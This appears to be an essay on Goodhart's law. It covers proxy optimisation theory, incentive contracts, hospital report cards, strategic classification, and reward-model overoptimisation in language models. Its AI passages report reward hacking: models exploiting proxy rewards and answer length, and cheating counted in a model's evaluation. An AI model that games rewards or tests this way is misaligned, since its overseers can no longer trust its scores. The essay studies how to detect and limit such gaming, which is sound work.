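| Stage | Starting at x = 3, y = 3 | Starting at x = 2, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Goal 6 | Goal 4 |
| All spare resources spent on x | x = 3.58, y = 3, goal 6.58 | x = 4, y = 2, goal 6 |
| Part of y given up | x = 4, y = 2, goal 6 | x = 4.2, y = 0.70, goal 4.90 |
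| y at its floor | x = 4.25, y = 0, goal 4.25 | x = 4.25, y = 0, goal 4.25 |

Both routes end at the same point. Compared with the baseline, the goal falls by 1.75 for the route that starts at (3, 3) and rises by 0.25 for the one that starts at (2, 2). In both cases, the goal ends below its peak. The proxy, the goal and the budget are the same for both routes, so we can't tell from these alone whether using the proxy would leave the goal lower than it was at the start.

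The discrepancy, proxy minus goal, is −y in this example. Starting from (3, 3), the proxy rises by 1.25 and the discrepancy rises by 3, from −3 to 0, so the goal falls by 1.75. Anyone who compared the proxy with the goal at the end would find them equal, even though the goal is then at its lowest.

Neth's other objection is that the compactness condition excludes any goal with a worst possible level, even though optimising a proxy can lower such a goal too. If U can never drop below some number u, every feasible state satisfies U ≥ u, and without floors the set of feasible states is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Neth gives an example by rescaling x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The optimiser still takes the same route past the same best state, but the compactness condition now fails.

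He proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every state that maximises the goal, so maximising the proxy cannot maximise the goal. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually lowers the goal below today's level. The start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance because no feasible state without beauty scores above 4.25, but the start at (2, 2) does not satisfy it.

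Some proxies pass both tests of usefulness. Suppose the goal is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x and y are non-negative and sum to at most 5. Maximising the proxy drives x to zero and y to 5, which also maximises the goal, at 10. The proxy omits x, which people value, but at the limit each unit of x displaces a unit of y, which adds twice as much to the goal.

Neth also defines two losses from using a proxy. The ideal loss is the goal's best attainable value minus its final value, and the actual loss is its starting value minus its final value. In the happiness example, the best attainable value is 6.64, so the ideal loss is 2.40 from either starting point, while the actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). The ideal loss is the most anyone should give up to find out the true goal and pursue it directly.

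Actual Balance is closer to a practical decision than compactness is, and it needs only a ranking of states, not a numerical scale for the goal. But it assumes much of its conclusion. The earlier theorem establishes that omitted features reach their floors, and Actual Balance adds that the world would be worse if one of them did. A ministry would have to judge whether schools that taught no history would be worse than its present schools, however well they taught reading. The results also concern only the long run, as Neth acknowledges, so a ministry that moves one hour a week from history to reading may never get past the peak.

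### Employees with several tasks

Economists studied this failure before machine learning researchers did. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares choosing a reward for an AI system to the principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs pay for a worker whose actions she can only partly observe.

In the model of Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees noisy measures of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measure. In their main case the worker's personal cost depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. If the employer can measure the first task but not the second, the worker chooses hours t₁ and t₂ to maximise

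(pay rate × t₁) − cost(t₁ + t₂).

An hour on the second task takes as much effort as an hour on the first but earns nothing, so the worker spends no time on it.

Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary works ten hours a week on lessons and divides them as the school asks, with five on tested skills and five on curiosity and creative thinking. Pupils need both, so their benefit is 2 × √(t₁ × t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the hours spent on each. With five hours on each, the benefit is 10. The school then offers a bonus for test scores. The teacher now works twelve hours, all on tested skills, and the benefit falls to zero. If the teacher cares only about pay and effort, as assumed here, even a tiny bonus is enough to shift all the hours to tested skills. It would take a larger bonus to do this if the teacher also cared about pupils.

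Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when a good, objective measure of one task exists and workers respond strongly to pay. The case for rewarding any task weakens as the tasks competing with it for the worker's time get harder to measure. They suggest this is why a magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed wage. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces but of lower quality, or wear out its machines. In an example from Prendergast (1999), a baseball player with a bonus for home runs may try to hit one when the team needs something else.

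### Why a highly correlated measure can still distort

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties. Risk reflects how much events outside the worker's control move the measure. Distortion reflects how far the actions that raise the measure differ from those that raise the goal. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, set out the mathematics. Let the list f contain the effect of one unit of each action on the goal, and the list g its effect on the measure. Following Baker, they gauge distortion by the angle θ between the two lists, where

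cos θ = (f · g) / (|f| × |g|).

The dot product f · g multiplies each action's two effects and adds up the results, and |f| and |g| are the lengths of f and g as vectors.

Suppose a school can take two actions.

| One unit of | Effect on learning | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Better reading lessons | +1 | +1 |
| Test practice in place of history | −1 | +2 |

If the ministry pays the school 1 per point scored, and each action costs the school half the square of the amount it does, the school does 1 unit of better lessons and 2 units of test practice. The score rises by 5 and learning falls by 1. Here f · g is −1 and the angle between them is about 108 degrees. At 0 degrees, each action changes the score in proportion to its effect on learning. At 90 degrees, a bonus raises the score and leaves learning unchanged, as drilling on past papers did in the opening example. Beyond 90 degrees,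 a bonus lowers learning.

None of this has to change the correlation between learning and scores. Suppose schools differ mainly in their pupils' home backgrounds, which contribute a standard deviation of 10 to both learning and scores, while independent influences contribute a standard deviation of 3 to each. The correlation is then 0.92. If every school responds to the bonus in the same way, the correlation stays at 0.92 even though pupils at every school learn less. The correlation came from differences among pupils, which the bonus does not change. It gave no information about what schools could do to raise their scores, because they had no reason to try before the bonus.

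In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, the best bonus rate without career concerns is

(f · g) / (|g|² + rσ²),

where r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the measure. In the example this is negative. A ministry that cannot sensibly pay schools for lower scores should therefore pay no bonus. The difficulty lies in knowing f, since the ministry would have to estimate what each possible response by a school would do to learning.

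Kaarbøe and Olsen add that removing the bonus may not remove the incentive to raise scores. High scores can make a teacher look talented and lead to a better salary later, or a head teacher may use them to decide who teaches which class. A test with no money attached can therefore still be a target, and if it is, it is unsuitable as an audit measure.

### Heart-surgery report cards

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing rates for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows more than the adjustment can include. Surgeons could therefore improve their figures by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die.

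*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. Most earlier studies had followed patients who had the operation. This study also followed about 1.77 million patients admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery afterwards. Surgeons have little influence over who is in this group, because a heart attack is an emergency. The study compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states over the same years, to remove the effects of lasting differences between states and of national trends.

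| Outcome within a year | Estimated effect of report cards |
|---|---|
| Deaths among bypass patients | Down 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points |
| Deaths among all heart-attack patients | Up 0.45 points, but statistically weak |
| Readmission with heart failure, healthier heart-attack patients | Down 0.2 points |
| Readmission with heart failure, sicker heart-attack patients | Up 2.1 points |
| Hospital spending per heart-attack patient | Up about 4 per cent |

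Deaths among sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, rose by 0.8 points, assuming the report cards took effect in 1993 in both states. That figure is the sum of two of the paper's estimates. The rise was smaller and not significant assuming the report cards took effect in New York in 1991.

Bypass patients in the two states were 4 to 5 per cent less ill, relative to bypass patients elsewhere, than before, as measured by their hospital use in the previous year, but there was no such change among heart-attack patients as a whole. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13 per cent, and healthier patients accounted for all the increase. Among sicker patients, the rate of angioplasty, an alternative treatment for blocked arteries, fell by about 1.6 percentage points,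 from a base of 8.8 per cent.

Researchers disagree mainly about why the death rate fell. Earlier studies of New York credited report cards with dramatic improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall among bypass patients alone, and attributed it to a change in which patients had the operation. In one survey they cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards. Other surveys found that the cards had little effect on decisions.

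The sicker patients had about 1.6 fewer angioplasties per hundred and roughly as many bypasses as before, but 2.1 more per hundred were readmitted with heart failure. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a readmission, that would not explain the whole increase. Dranove and colleagues consider the increase plausible because treatment was also slower and other practices probably changed in ways they could not observe. When they compared New York and Pennsylvania with only three neighbouring states, the increase was about 1.5 per hundred and the effect on spending was no longer statistically significant. Only two states adopted these report cards, so an unrelated change in either could have influenced the results, and the reported margins of error may be too narrow.

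The report cards also seem to have given patients useful information. Hospitals' heart-attack patients became more alike, and teaching hospitals treated a growing share of the severely ill, as one would expect if sicker patients sought out better hospitals. Healthcare Economist's blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that selection by surgeons is hard to isolate when patients are choosing hospitals at the same time. But movement between hospitals would not by itself explain why bypass patients became healthier across both states.

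Dranove and colleagues judge that the report cards did more harm than good in their first few years. They do not extend this judgement to all report cards, or to the long run, when weak surgeons might stop operating and others might improve. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, so a hospital could not improve its figure just by declining to operate. In those states, the researchers found no consistent evidence of a shift in who received surgery, and readmissions with heart failure fell by 0.6 points relative to other states.

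### Measuring the goal at several levels of pressure

To detect active harm, someone has to measure the goal independently at several levels of optimisation pressure and plot it against the proxy. One level should be no pressure at all, as a baseline. A ministry could randomly assign schools to receive no bonus, a small one or a large one, and give a broad audit test to a sample of pupils in each group. An AI developer can save copies of a model during training and test each one.

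The audit has to cover the subjects that the proxy leaves out and everyone whom optimisation might push out of the figures. A study of bypass patients alone would have missed the sick patients whom surgeons turned away. Similarly, a school audit that tests only the pupils present on the day could miss those the school has encouraged to stay at home. The safest group to follow is one whose membership the people under pressure cannot change, such as everyone enrolled before the bonus began.

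Two measurements of the goal are rarely enough to show how optimising the proxy affects it. In Neth's example, the goal rises from 6 at (3, 3) to 6.58, then is back at 6 and still falling at (4, 2). An auditor who measured only at those two points might conclude that the proxy had made no difference. On the route from (2, 2), an auditor who measured only at the start and finish would see a small gain, from 4 to 4.25, and would not know that stopping earlier could have left the goal at 6.

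It also helps to plot the goal against the optimisation pressure, such as the size of the bonus or the length of training. Near the end of Neth's example, the goal drops from 4.90 to 4.25 while the proxy rises by only 0.05. On a plot against the proxy, this is a nearly vertical drop at the right-hand edge, and a small error in measuring the proxy could hide it. Plotting the goal against the length of the optimisation spreads the drop out.

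Chance alone can produce an apparent peak. Suppose a developer saves ten copies of a model, all of which would answer 60 per cent of questions correctly in the long run, and tests each on 400 fresh questions. Each score will typically be off by about 2.4 percentage points, and the highest of the ten will be about 3.8 points too high on average. A developer who compares that score with a later one will see a decline that never happened. Retesting the apparent best copy and the final copy on new questions avoids this mistake. New questions are also necessary if the developer used the old ones to decide when to stop training, because the old ones are then no longer an audit measure.

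When researchers can't assign a target at random, they can compare people or organisations that have the target with those that don't, as Dranove and colleagues did when they used the other states as a comparison.

### Reward models and a simulated judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made such measurements on language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a model to produce answers that people prefer, using a reward model that predicts human judgments. Because testing every stage with people would be expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with another reward model, the "gold" model. They trained proxy reward models on its judgments of pairs of answers, then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold model rated the results.

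They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers earn higher proxy scores. They measured the pressure by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

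- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and depend on the size of the proxy reward model. With both methods, the gold score rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues noted that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy model produces very similar curves, and they saw visually similar results in a second set of tasks. They also varied the amount of training data for the proxies, but found a less tidy pattern.

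A little calculus locates the two kinds of harm on these curves.

| Method | Harm from the peak begins at | Harm from the baseline begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d = α/(2β) | d = α/β, four times the KL divergence at the peak |
| Reinforcement learning | d = e^(α/β − 1) | d = e^(α/β), about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak |

If the formulas hold well beyond the peak, the gold score stays above its starting level over a wide range of further optimisation. For best-of-n, that range can be enormous. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or picking the best of about 150 answers. It returns to its starting level at a KL divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million answers to each question. Nobody would have a practical reason to generate that many, and a formula fitted to much smaller numbers may not predict the result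 well.

The simulated judge limits what the experiment can establish about people. The gold model imitates human judgment imperfectly, so its score can keep rising while people's opinion of the answers falls, or the reverse. If a proxy learns a flaw from the gold model's judgments, the experiment won't detect it, because both models will reward it. Human judges also disagree and make mistakes, so proxies trained on their choices may have different errors from proxies trained on the gold model's. The curves are good evidence that optimising one model's score can eventually lower another's, but they don't show how much optimisation would make answers worse for actual users.

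Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. They counted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The evidence is stronger for a peak than for either formula, and the point where the model would become worse than the baseline depends on which formula is right.

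Rafailov and colleagues also looked at length, which a model can easily exploit if judges tend to prefer longer answers. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse. Fixing one known fault in a proxy leaves the others, which the optimiser may then rely on more heavily.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' experiment as the closest empirical predecessor of its own work, which aims to quantify how over-optimisation limits the performance training can achieve. It defines over-optimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, so the harm is measured from the true reward's peak.

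Where questions have known answers, as in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment, researchers can measure the goal without a simulated judge.

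## Protecting or restoring a measure's information

When test scores no longer show which schools teach well, an education ministry has several remedies. It makes sense to start with those that don't require predicting how schools will respond, such as an independent audit or new test questions. Mathematical corrections come later because they need more data and stronger assumptions.

None of these remedies stops harm that a target is already doing to the goal, such as the loss of history lessons.

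### Keeping an audit measure out of all rewards

Suppose the ministry gives a broad test to a sample of pupils, then cuts the bonus of any school whose audit results lag behind its official scores. Schools now have a reason to prepare for the audit too, and it will start to lose information in the same way as the official test. It is safer to test a few pupils in each school and publish results only for the country or for large groups of schools, so that no head teacher is judged on the results. However, the ministry then cannot use the audit to correct any single school's score.

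The audit should start before the target takes effect, because most later remedies need clean data, from people who had no reason to manipulate the measure. Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, suggest getting such data from the period before a decision rule takes effect or from places where the incentive does not exist.

Kaur and colleagues study Medicare Advantage, a programme in which the American government pays private insurers more for patients with more serious recorded diagnoses. Insurers can therefore earn more by recording extra or more severe conditions. An official commission projected that this practice, known as upcoding, would cost the government $40 billion in 2025. For clean data, the researchers used simulated patients based on a national survey in which people reported their own health conditions and their answers did not affect insurers'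 payments. These data also contain errors, since people forget diagnoses or never receive them, but those errors do not grow when the government pays more for a condition.

### Hiding or renewing the questions

New questions work well against memorisation. If all 40 words of the magazine's vocabulary test had leaked, 40 new words would restore the stronger applicant's original advantage.

The new questions have to differ from the old ones in ways that teachers cannot predict, and those that Texas wrote each year were too similar. Writing new questions also costs money and makes results harder to compare across years, because a new test may be easier than the last. Test designers usually address the comparison problem by repeating a few secret questions, but these can leak.

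An organisation can also hide the rule that turns data into decisions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured the benefit of this with a smartphone app in Kenya. The app recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to what it predicted about them. Some could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had high incomes. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the prediction rule. Disclosing the rule reduced the performance of standard prediction methods by 23 per cent, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants.

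Secrecy therefore protected a good deal of information in this experiment. But *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) points out that people who cannot see a rule still try to manipulate it. They may also eventually work it out, and Björkegren and colleagues warn that the damage can then come at an unexpected time. Secrecy also hurts honest people, because those refused a loan cannot find out why. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that use their data, which limits how much an organisation can hide.

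#### Private and renewed AI test sets

Some owners of AI benchmarks keep their questions private, and others keep adding problems written after the current models' training. The exposure of SWE-bench Verified's problems is evidence that a public set can lose information as it ages, but it doesn't show that a private set would have kept it.

To test whether keeping questions private limits their exposure, an evaluator could write one large batch of questions, randomly assign each to a public or a private set, and compare models' scores on the two sets over several years. If scores rose higher on the public set, the likely reason would be that models had more exposure to its questions. If no gap appeared, either both sets had leaked or neither had.

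Such a comparison needs many questions. For a model that answers 60 per cent correctly, the difference between its scores on two sets of 400 questions has a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the typical error to 2.5 points would take about 770 questions in each set.

Questions are also hard to keep private when a model runs on its developer's computers, because every test sends the questions there and the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep them. Even without reading the questions, a developer can select for them by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best, so evaluators need to limit the number of attempts. Outsiders also cannot check private questions for mistakes. Auditors could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public. The owner of a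 private set would need to pay independent reviewers to look for such faults in confidence.

### Inspecting a random sample

Close inspection of every school would be expensive, but a modest chance of inspection can be enough if the penalty is large. Suppose each point of inflation is worth s to a school. An inspector visits each school with probability p, finds and removes any inflation there, and fines the school f for each point. The expected gain from one more point is

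(1 − p) × s − p × f,

which is zero when p = s/(s + f). If the fine is four times the gain, inspecting one school in five removes the incentive. Without a fine, the same inspections would reduce the gain from inflation by only 20 per cent.

Random selection also gives a fair estimate of average inflation. If inflation varies between schools with a standard deviation of 10 points, a random sample of 50 schools estimates the average with a typical error of 1.4 points. Inspectors who visited only schools they suspected would catch more cheating per visit, but could not tell how common it was elsewhere. A ministry can make both random and targeted visits if it estimates the average from the random ones alone.

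Inspectors can recognise a doctored answer sheet, but heavy drilling on past papers breaks no rule, so a fine for it would be hard to justify. They could instead retest pupils with unfamiliar questions and use the new scores. Similarly, an AI evaluator can read a random sample of a model's successful attempts to see how many were honest. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied greatly depending on how cheating was treated.

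### Replacing the measure

Replacing a measure helps if the new one is closer to the goal, as Britain's inflation target of 1992 was, or harder to manipulate. A high correlation with the goal in old data doesn't show either. Björkegren and colleagues offered participants money to change particular habits, which let them measure how hard each was to change. Participants found it easier to change the number of texts they sent than the number of calls they made, outgoing communication than incoming, and the average length of calls than its variability.

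People can start to manipulate a replacement measure as soon as they guess its purpose. Björkegren and colleagues cite a census in Indonesia that added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent, apparently to look poorer and qualify for benefits.

Kaur and colleagues show that dropping the most manipulable measure is not always an improvement. In one example, the first of two measures predicts the outcome as well as any measure could, but nobody knows how strongly people will manipulate it. The second has a correlation of 0.98 with the first and is harder to manipulate. They compare rules for using these measures by their worst additional squared error across the range of people's possible responses, on a scale where the predictable part of the outcome has a variance of 1.

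| Rule | Worst additional error |
|---|---|
| Use only the second measure, at its ordinary weight | 0.270 |
| Use both measures, with reduced weights | 0.240 |
| Use only the second measure, with a reduced weight | 0.172 |

Replacing the first measure without reducing the weight on its substitute was worse than keeping both. The substitute is also unusually good. If its correlation were lower, dropping the first measure would lose more information.

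In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare removed protein-calorie malnutrition and angina from its payment formula because of concerns about upcoding. It also gave diabetes with and without complications the same weight, so an insurer no longer gains by recording complications. A published proposal would remove the ten groups of diagnoses that contributed most to heavier coding.

Kaur and colleagues simulated this proposal with 5,000 patients and 30 conditions. Their own method kept 25 conditions, including all six in the data that belonged to the ten groups, and reduced the weights. It did better than the proposal, and its squared error was about 40 per cent lower than when they kept every condition and chose only how much to reduce the weights. But the simulated insurers behaved exactly as the model assumes, and the method was given the true manipulation costs, so the improvement could be smaller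 in practice.

### Giving the measure less weight

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A school's score equals its learning, G, as long as nobody uses the score. Learning has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The ministry then predicts each school's learning by multiplying its score by a weight, b, and gives more money to schools with higher predictions. Each school responds by adding b × k to its score, where k varies between schools with a variance of 1 and is unrelated to learning. The ministry knows the average of k and subtracts its effect, so only the differences between schools remain. The prediction is therefore

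b × (G + b × k) = bG + b²k,

and its average squared error is

(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in learning. The second is the loss from manipulation, which grows quickly because a higher weight both encourages manipulation and increases its effect on the prediction.

| Weight | How the ministry arrives at it | Error from lost information | Error from misusing the scores | Total error |
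|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the scores | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Keeps the old weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.68 | Re-estimates until the weight settles | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |

At the old weight, the predictions are as bad as if the ministry had no measure. It can improve them by using an audit to estimate how scores now relate to learning. The best weight for those scores is 1/(1 + b²), or 0.5. Schools then manipulate less, which makes the scores more reliable, so the next estimate is 0.8. Later estimates are 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and they settle at about 0.68.

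The ministry does better still if it announces a weight of 0.59 and keeps to it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) proves that under assumptions like these the best weight is always below the one where re-estimation settles. The proof splits the error into the two parts in the table. At 0.68 the ministry is making the best possible use of the scores, so a slightly lower weight adds almost no error from misuse. But it reduces manipulation straight away, which makes the scores more informative. Lowering the weight further keeps helping until the extra error from misuse cancels the gain in information.

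The promise is difficult to keep because, once schools have responded to a weight of 0.59, the ministry could reduce the error to 0.258 by switching to 0.74, the best weight for the scores they have produced. But if schools expect the switch, they manipulate more, and the error at 0.74 is 0.370. The ministry therefore needs a way to bind itself, such as a formula set in law.

Competition can also make commitment impossible. Frankel and Kartik note that when many colleges use the same admissions test, no single college has much influence on how hard applicants prepare for it. Each does best by using all the information in the scores it receives, so the colleges end up near the settled weight, and admissions are less accurate than they could be.

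Re-estimation may never settle. Suppose schools respond three times as strongly, so that the error is (1 − b)² + 9b⁴. If the ministry starts at a weight of 1 and keeps re-estimating, its weights end up alternating between about 0.13 and 0.87, with errors of 0.76 and 5.2. The best fixed weight is one third, with an error of 0.56. Even ignoring the scores would be better than re-estimating, since it gives an error of 1 rather than an average of about 3.

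Frankel and Kartik identify cases where lowering the weight is the wrong remedy. A college may value the ability to prepare for a test because it helps students in later courses. In the original illustration, if k makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the college wants to predict, and G the rest, the best weight is higher than the settled one. An organisation that wants people to put in more effort may also prefer a higher weight. And if the people with the lowest natural scores manipulate most, scores can bunch together but stay in the right order, and the best weight can then be above 1.

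Remedies can reinforce each other. If inspections halved every school's manipulation, the best weight in the original illustration would rise from 0.59 to 0.77 and the error would fall from 0.289 to 0.141.

A lower weight also weakens the incentive that can harm the goal, but the weight that predicts best may still leave much of the harm. In the earlier example of a school that could improve its reading lessons or replace history with test practice, paying 1 per point lowered learning by 1, and paying 0.59 per point would still lower it by 0.59.

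### Modelling how people will respond

Subtracting the average manipulation, as the ministry does in the illustration, requires forecasting it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), co-written by the economist the law is named after, shows how to do this. In its model, a statistician has clean data from the past, publishes a prediction formula, and then applies it to new people who manipulate their data. Everyone faces the same manipulation costs, which the statistician knows.

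Suppose a lender's formula gives one habit a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, and changing either habit by an amount a costs the borrower a². Borrowers increase each habit until the next bit of change costs as much as it adds to their prediction, which happens at 1.5 for the first habit and 0.5 for the second. Everyone's prediction then rises by

3 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 5.

This equals (3² + 1²)/2, half the sum of the squared weights. With quadratic costs like these, the bias is always proportional to that sum.

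Ridge regression, an existing statistical method, limits the sum of a formula's squared weights to stop it from fitting accidental patterns in the data. A tighter limit also reduces the bias from manipulation. Lasso, a related method, limits the sum of the weights' absolute values. Hennessy and Goodhart show that the bias approaches this sum when the cost of changing a habit rises extremely steeply, so that a change of less than one unit costs almost nothing and a larger one is prohibitively expensive. Everyone then changes each habit by about one unit, whatever its weight.

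These penalties are a crude remedy because they also shrink useful weights. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, Lasso dropped a habit that was hard to manipulate before one that was easy to manipulate, because the latter had predicted better in the clean data.

If the lender knows the costs, it can remove the bias exactly. In the example, all borrowers add the same amount, so the lender keeps both weights and subtracts 5 from every prediction. If costs depend on the percentage change instead, borrowers with higher true values add more, and the lender has to reduce the weights. Suppose clean data give a weight of 4, and a weight of 2 leads all borrowers to report twice their true value. A weight of 2 on the reported value then gives the same prediction as a weight of 4 on the true value.

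Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general procedure that covers both cases:

1. Choose a candidate set of weights.
2. Calculate how the people in the clean data would have manipulated their values if they had faced those weights, and change the data accordingly.
3. Measure how well the candidate weights predict the known outcomes from the changed data.
4. Repeat for other candidates and keep the best.

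They suggest that the procedure might also work when people differ in their costs. In the school illustration, it would give the weight of 0.59, since it minimises the same error. It could not remove that error, because knowing how much k varies does not reveal any particular school's k.

Accurate predictions do not stop people from wasting effort. In the lender's example, each borrower spends 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5 on manipulation and gains nothing, because the lender subtracts the whole effect. But a borrower who stopped while the others continued would save 2.5 and lose 5. Averaging two formulas can reduce the waste. If a second formula has weights of 1 and 3, the average has weights of 2 and 2, and the cost per borrower falls to 2. Statisticians have little reason to consider these costs, so Hennessy and Goodhart expect them to choose larger weights than is best for society.

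The Kenyan experiment tested this kind of forecast on real people. Björkegren and colleagues used the costs they had measured to train prediction rules that allowed for manipulation. When participants were trying to earn rewards, these rules were more accurate on average than Lasso rules. Disclosing the new rules reduced their performance by 9.3 per cent (standard error 4.2 points), compared with 23 per cent for the Lasso rules. This is much better evidence than a simulation, although estimating the costs required a separate experiment. Weekly payouts were only about $5, the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, and people might respond differently when more money is at stake.

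### When the costs are unknown

An exact correction can do badly if the forecast behind it is wrong. In another example from Kaur and colleagues, a measure predicts an outcome perfectly in clean data, apart from unavoidable noise. At full weight, people will raise the measure by between 0.5 and 2.5 units, with a best guess of 1.5. At half weight, they will raise it by half as much. The table leaves out the unavoidable noise, and its last two rows apply Kaur and colleagues' formula to rules they did not consider.

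| Rule | Squared error if the guess is right | Worst squared error in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight, subtract 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half weight, subtract nothing | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Half weight, subtract 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Weight of 0.59, subtract 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The exact correction has no error if the guess is right, but its worst error is as large as the error from having no measure. Halving the weight limits the damage because people manipulate the measure less and their manipulation has less influence. Combining a lower weight with a smaller correction is better still. As in the school illustration, the best weight is 0.59, with a worst error of 0.29. Being unsure by up to 1 unit about how everyone will respond does as much damage here as a standard deviation of 1 in how different schools respond.

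Kaur and colleagues say these examples barely begin to address the problem. Specifying a range of possible responses still requires some knowledge, and if the true response lies outside that range, the worst error will be larger than the table shows.

### Yes-or-no decisions and genuine improvement

Computer scientists study similar problems under the name "strategic classification". *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes the standard version as a game in which an organisation chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who then spend resources changing their data to get a better result.

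Suppose a lender wants to approve borrowers whose honest credit score is at least 60, and anyone can add up to 10 points by manipulation. A pass mark of 70 selects exactly the right people. The lender loses nothing when a borrower with an honest score of 65 manipulates to reach 70, since that borrower deserved the loan. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) makes the general point that manipulation harms the decision-maker only in cases it should reject. The borrower still has to go to the trouble of manipulating the score. And if some people can add 15 points and others only 5, no single pass mark works, because at 70 the first group passes with an honest score of 55 while the second needs 65.

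A related field, performative prediction, studies predictions that change the data they are about, whether or not anyone intends manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues credit researchers in this field with working out when repeated retraining can cope with such changes. Even when retraining settles on a stable rule, that rule may not be the best one. In the school illustration, re-estimation settles on a weight of 0.68, but the best weight is 0.59.

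Most of these models treat every response as manipulation. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops this assumption, because the same action can change both the data and the outcome. A borrower who pays off old debts gets a better credit score and may become more likely to repay the next loan. If the lender subtracts the whole increase as manipulation, it will underestimate borrowers who have improved. Before discounting a rise in scores, an organisation needs audit data from after the change to find out how much of the rise is genuine.

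## Limiting the harm from optimisation

When schools drop history to raise their reading scores, the ministry can shrink the bonus or add history to the test. Shrinking the bonus weakens the incentive to raise scores, while adding history changes what schools are rewarded for. AI developers have the same choice. They can limit optimisation by training a model less or penalising it for moving away from a model they trust, or they can improve the reward. A limit can help even if nobody knows what the proxy leaves out, but it also reduces the gains from optimising a good proxy. Changing the proxy mainly helps with faults that someone has found.

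### Stopping early

A developer who can measure the goal during training can stop training when performance on the goal starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule for developers who cannot measure the goal but can put an upper limit on how far the proxy differs from it.

The study used small simulated worlds, such as a grid in which an agent has to reach a corner. A reward in such a world is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state. The agent's behaviour is a second list, of how often it takes each action in each state, and its total reward is the dot product of the two lists. As in Baker's account of distortion, the angle θ between the proxy and the goal measures how much they differ.

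Training moves the agent's behaviour in some direction. If that direction makes an angle φ with the proxy, the proxy rises at a rate proportional to cos φ. At first the agent can move straight towards higher proxy reward, so φ is zero. Later it reaches the limits of what is possible in its world and has to turn, so φ grows. The goal lies within θ of the proxy, so its angle with the direction of movement is at most φ + θ. It can fall only if that angle exceeds 90 degrees, which requires

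cos φ < sin θ.

The rule is therefore to stop training when the proxy's rate of gain drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is at most 30 degrees, the cut-off is half the maximum rate. It is 17 per cent for 10 degrees and 87 per cent for 60 degrees.

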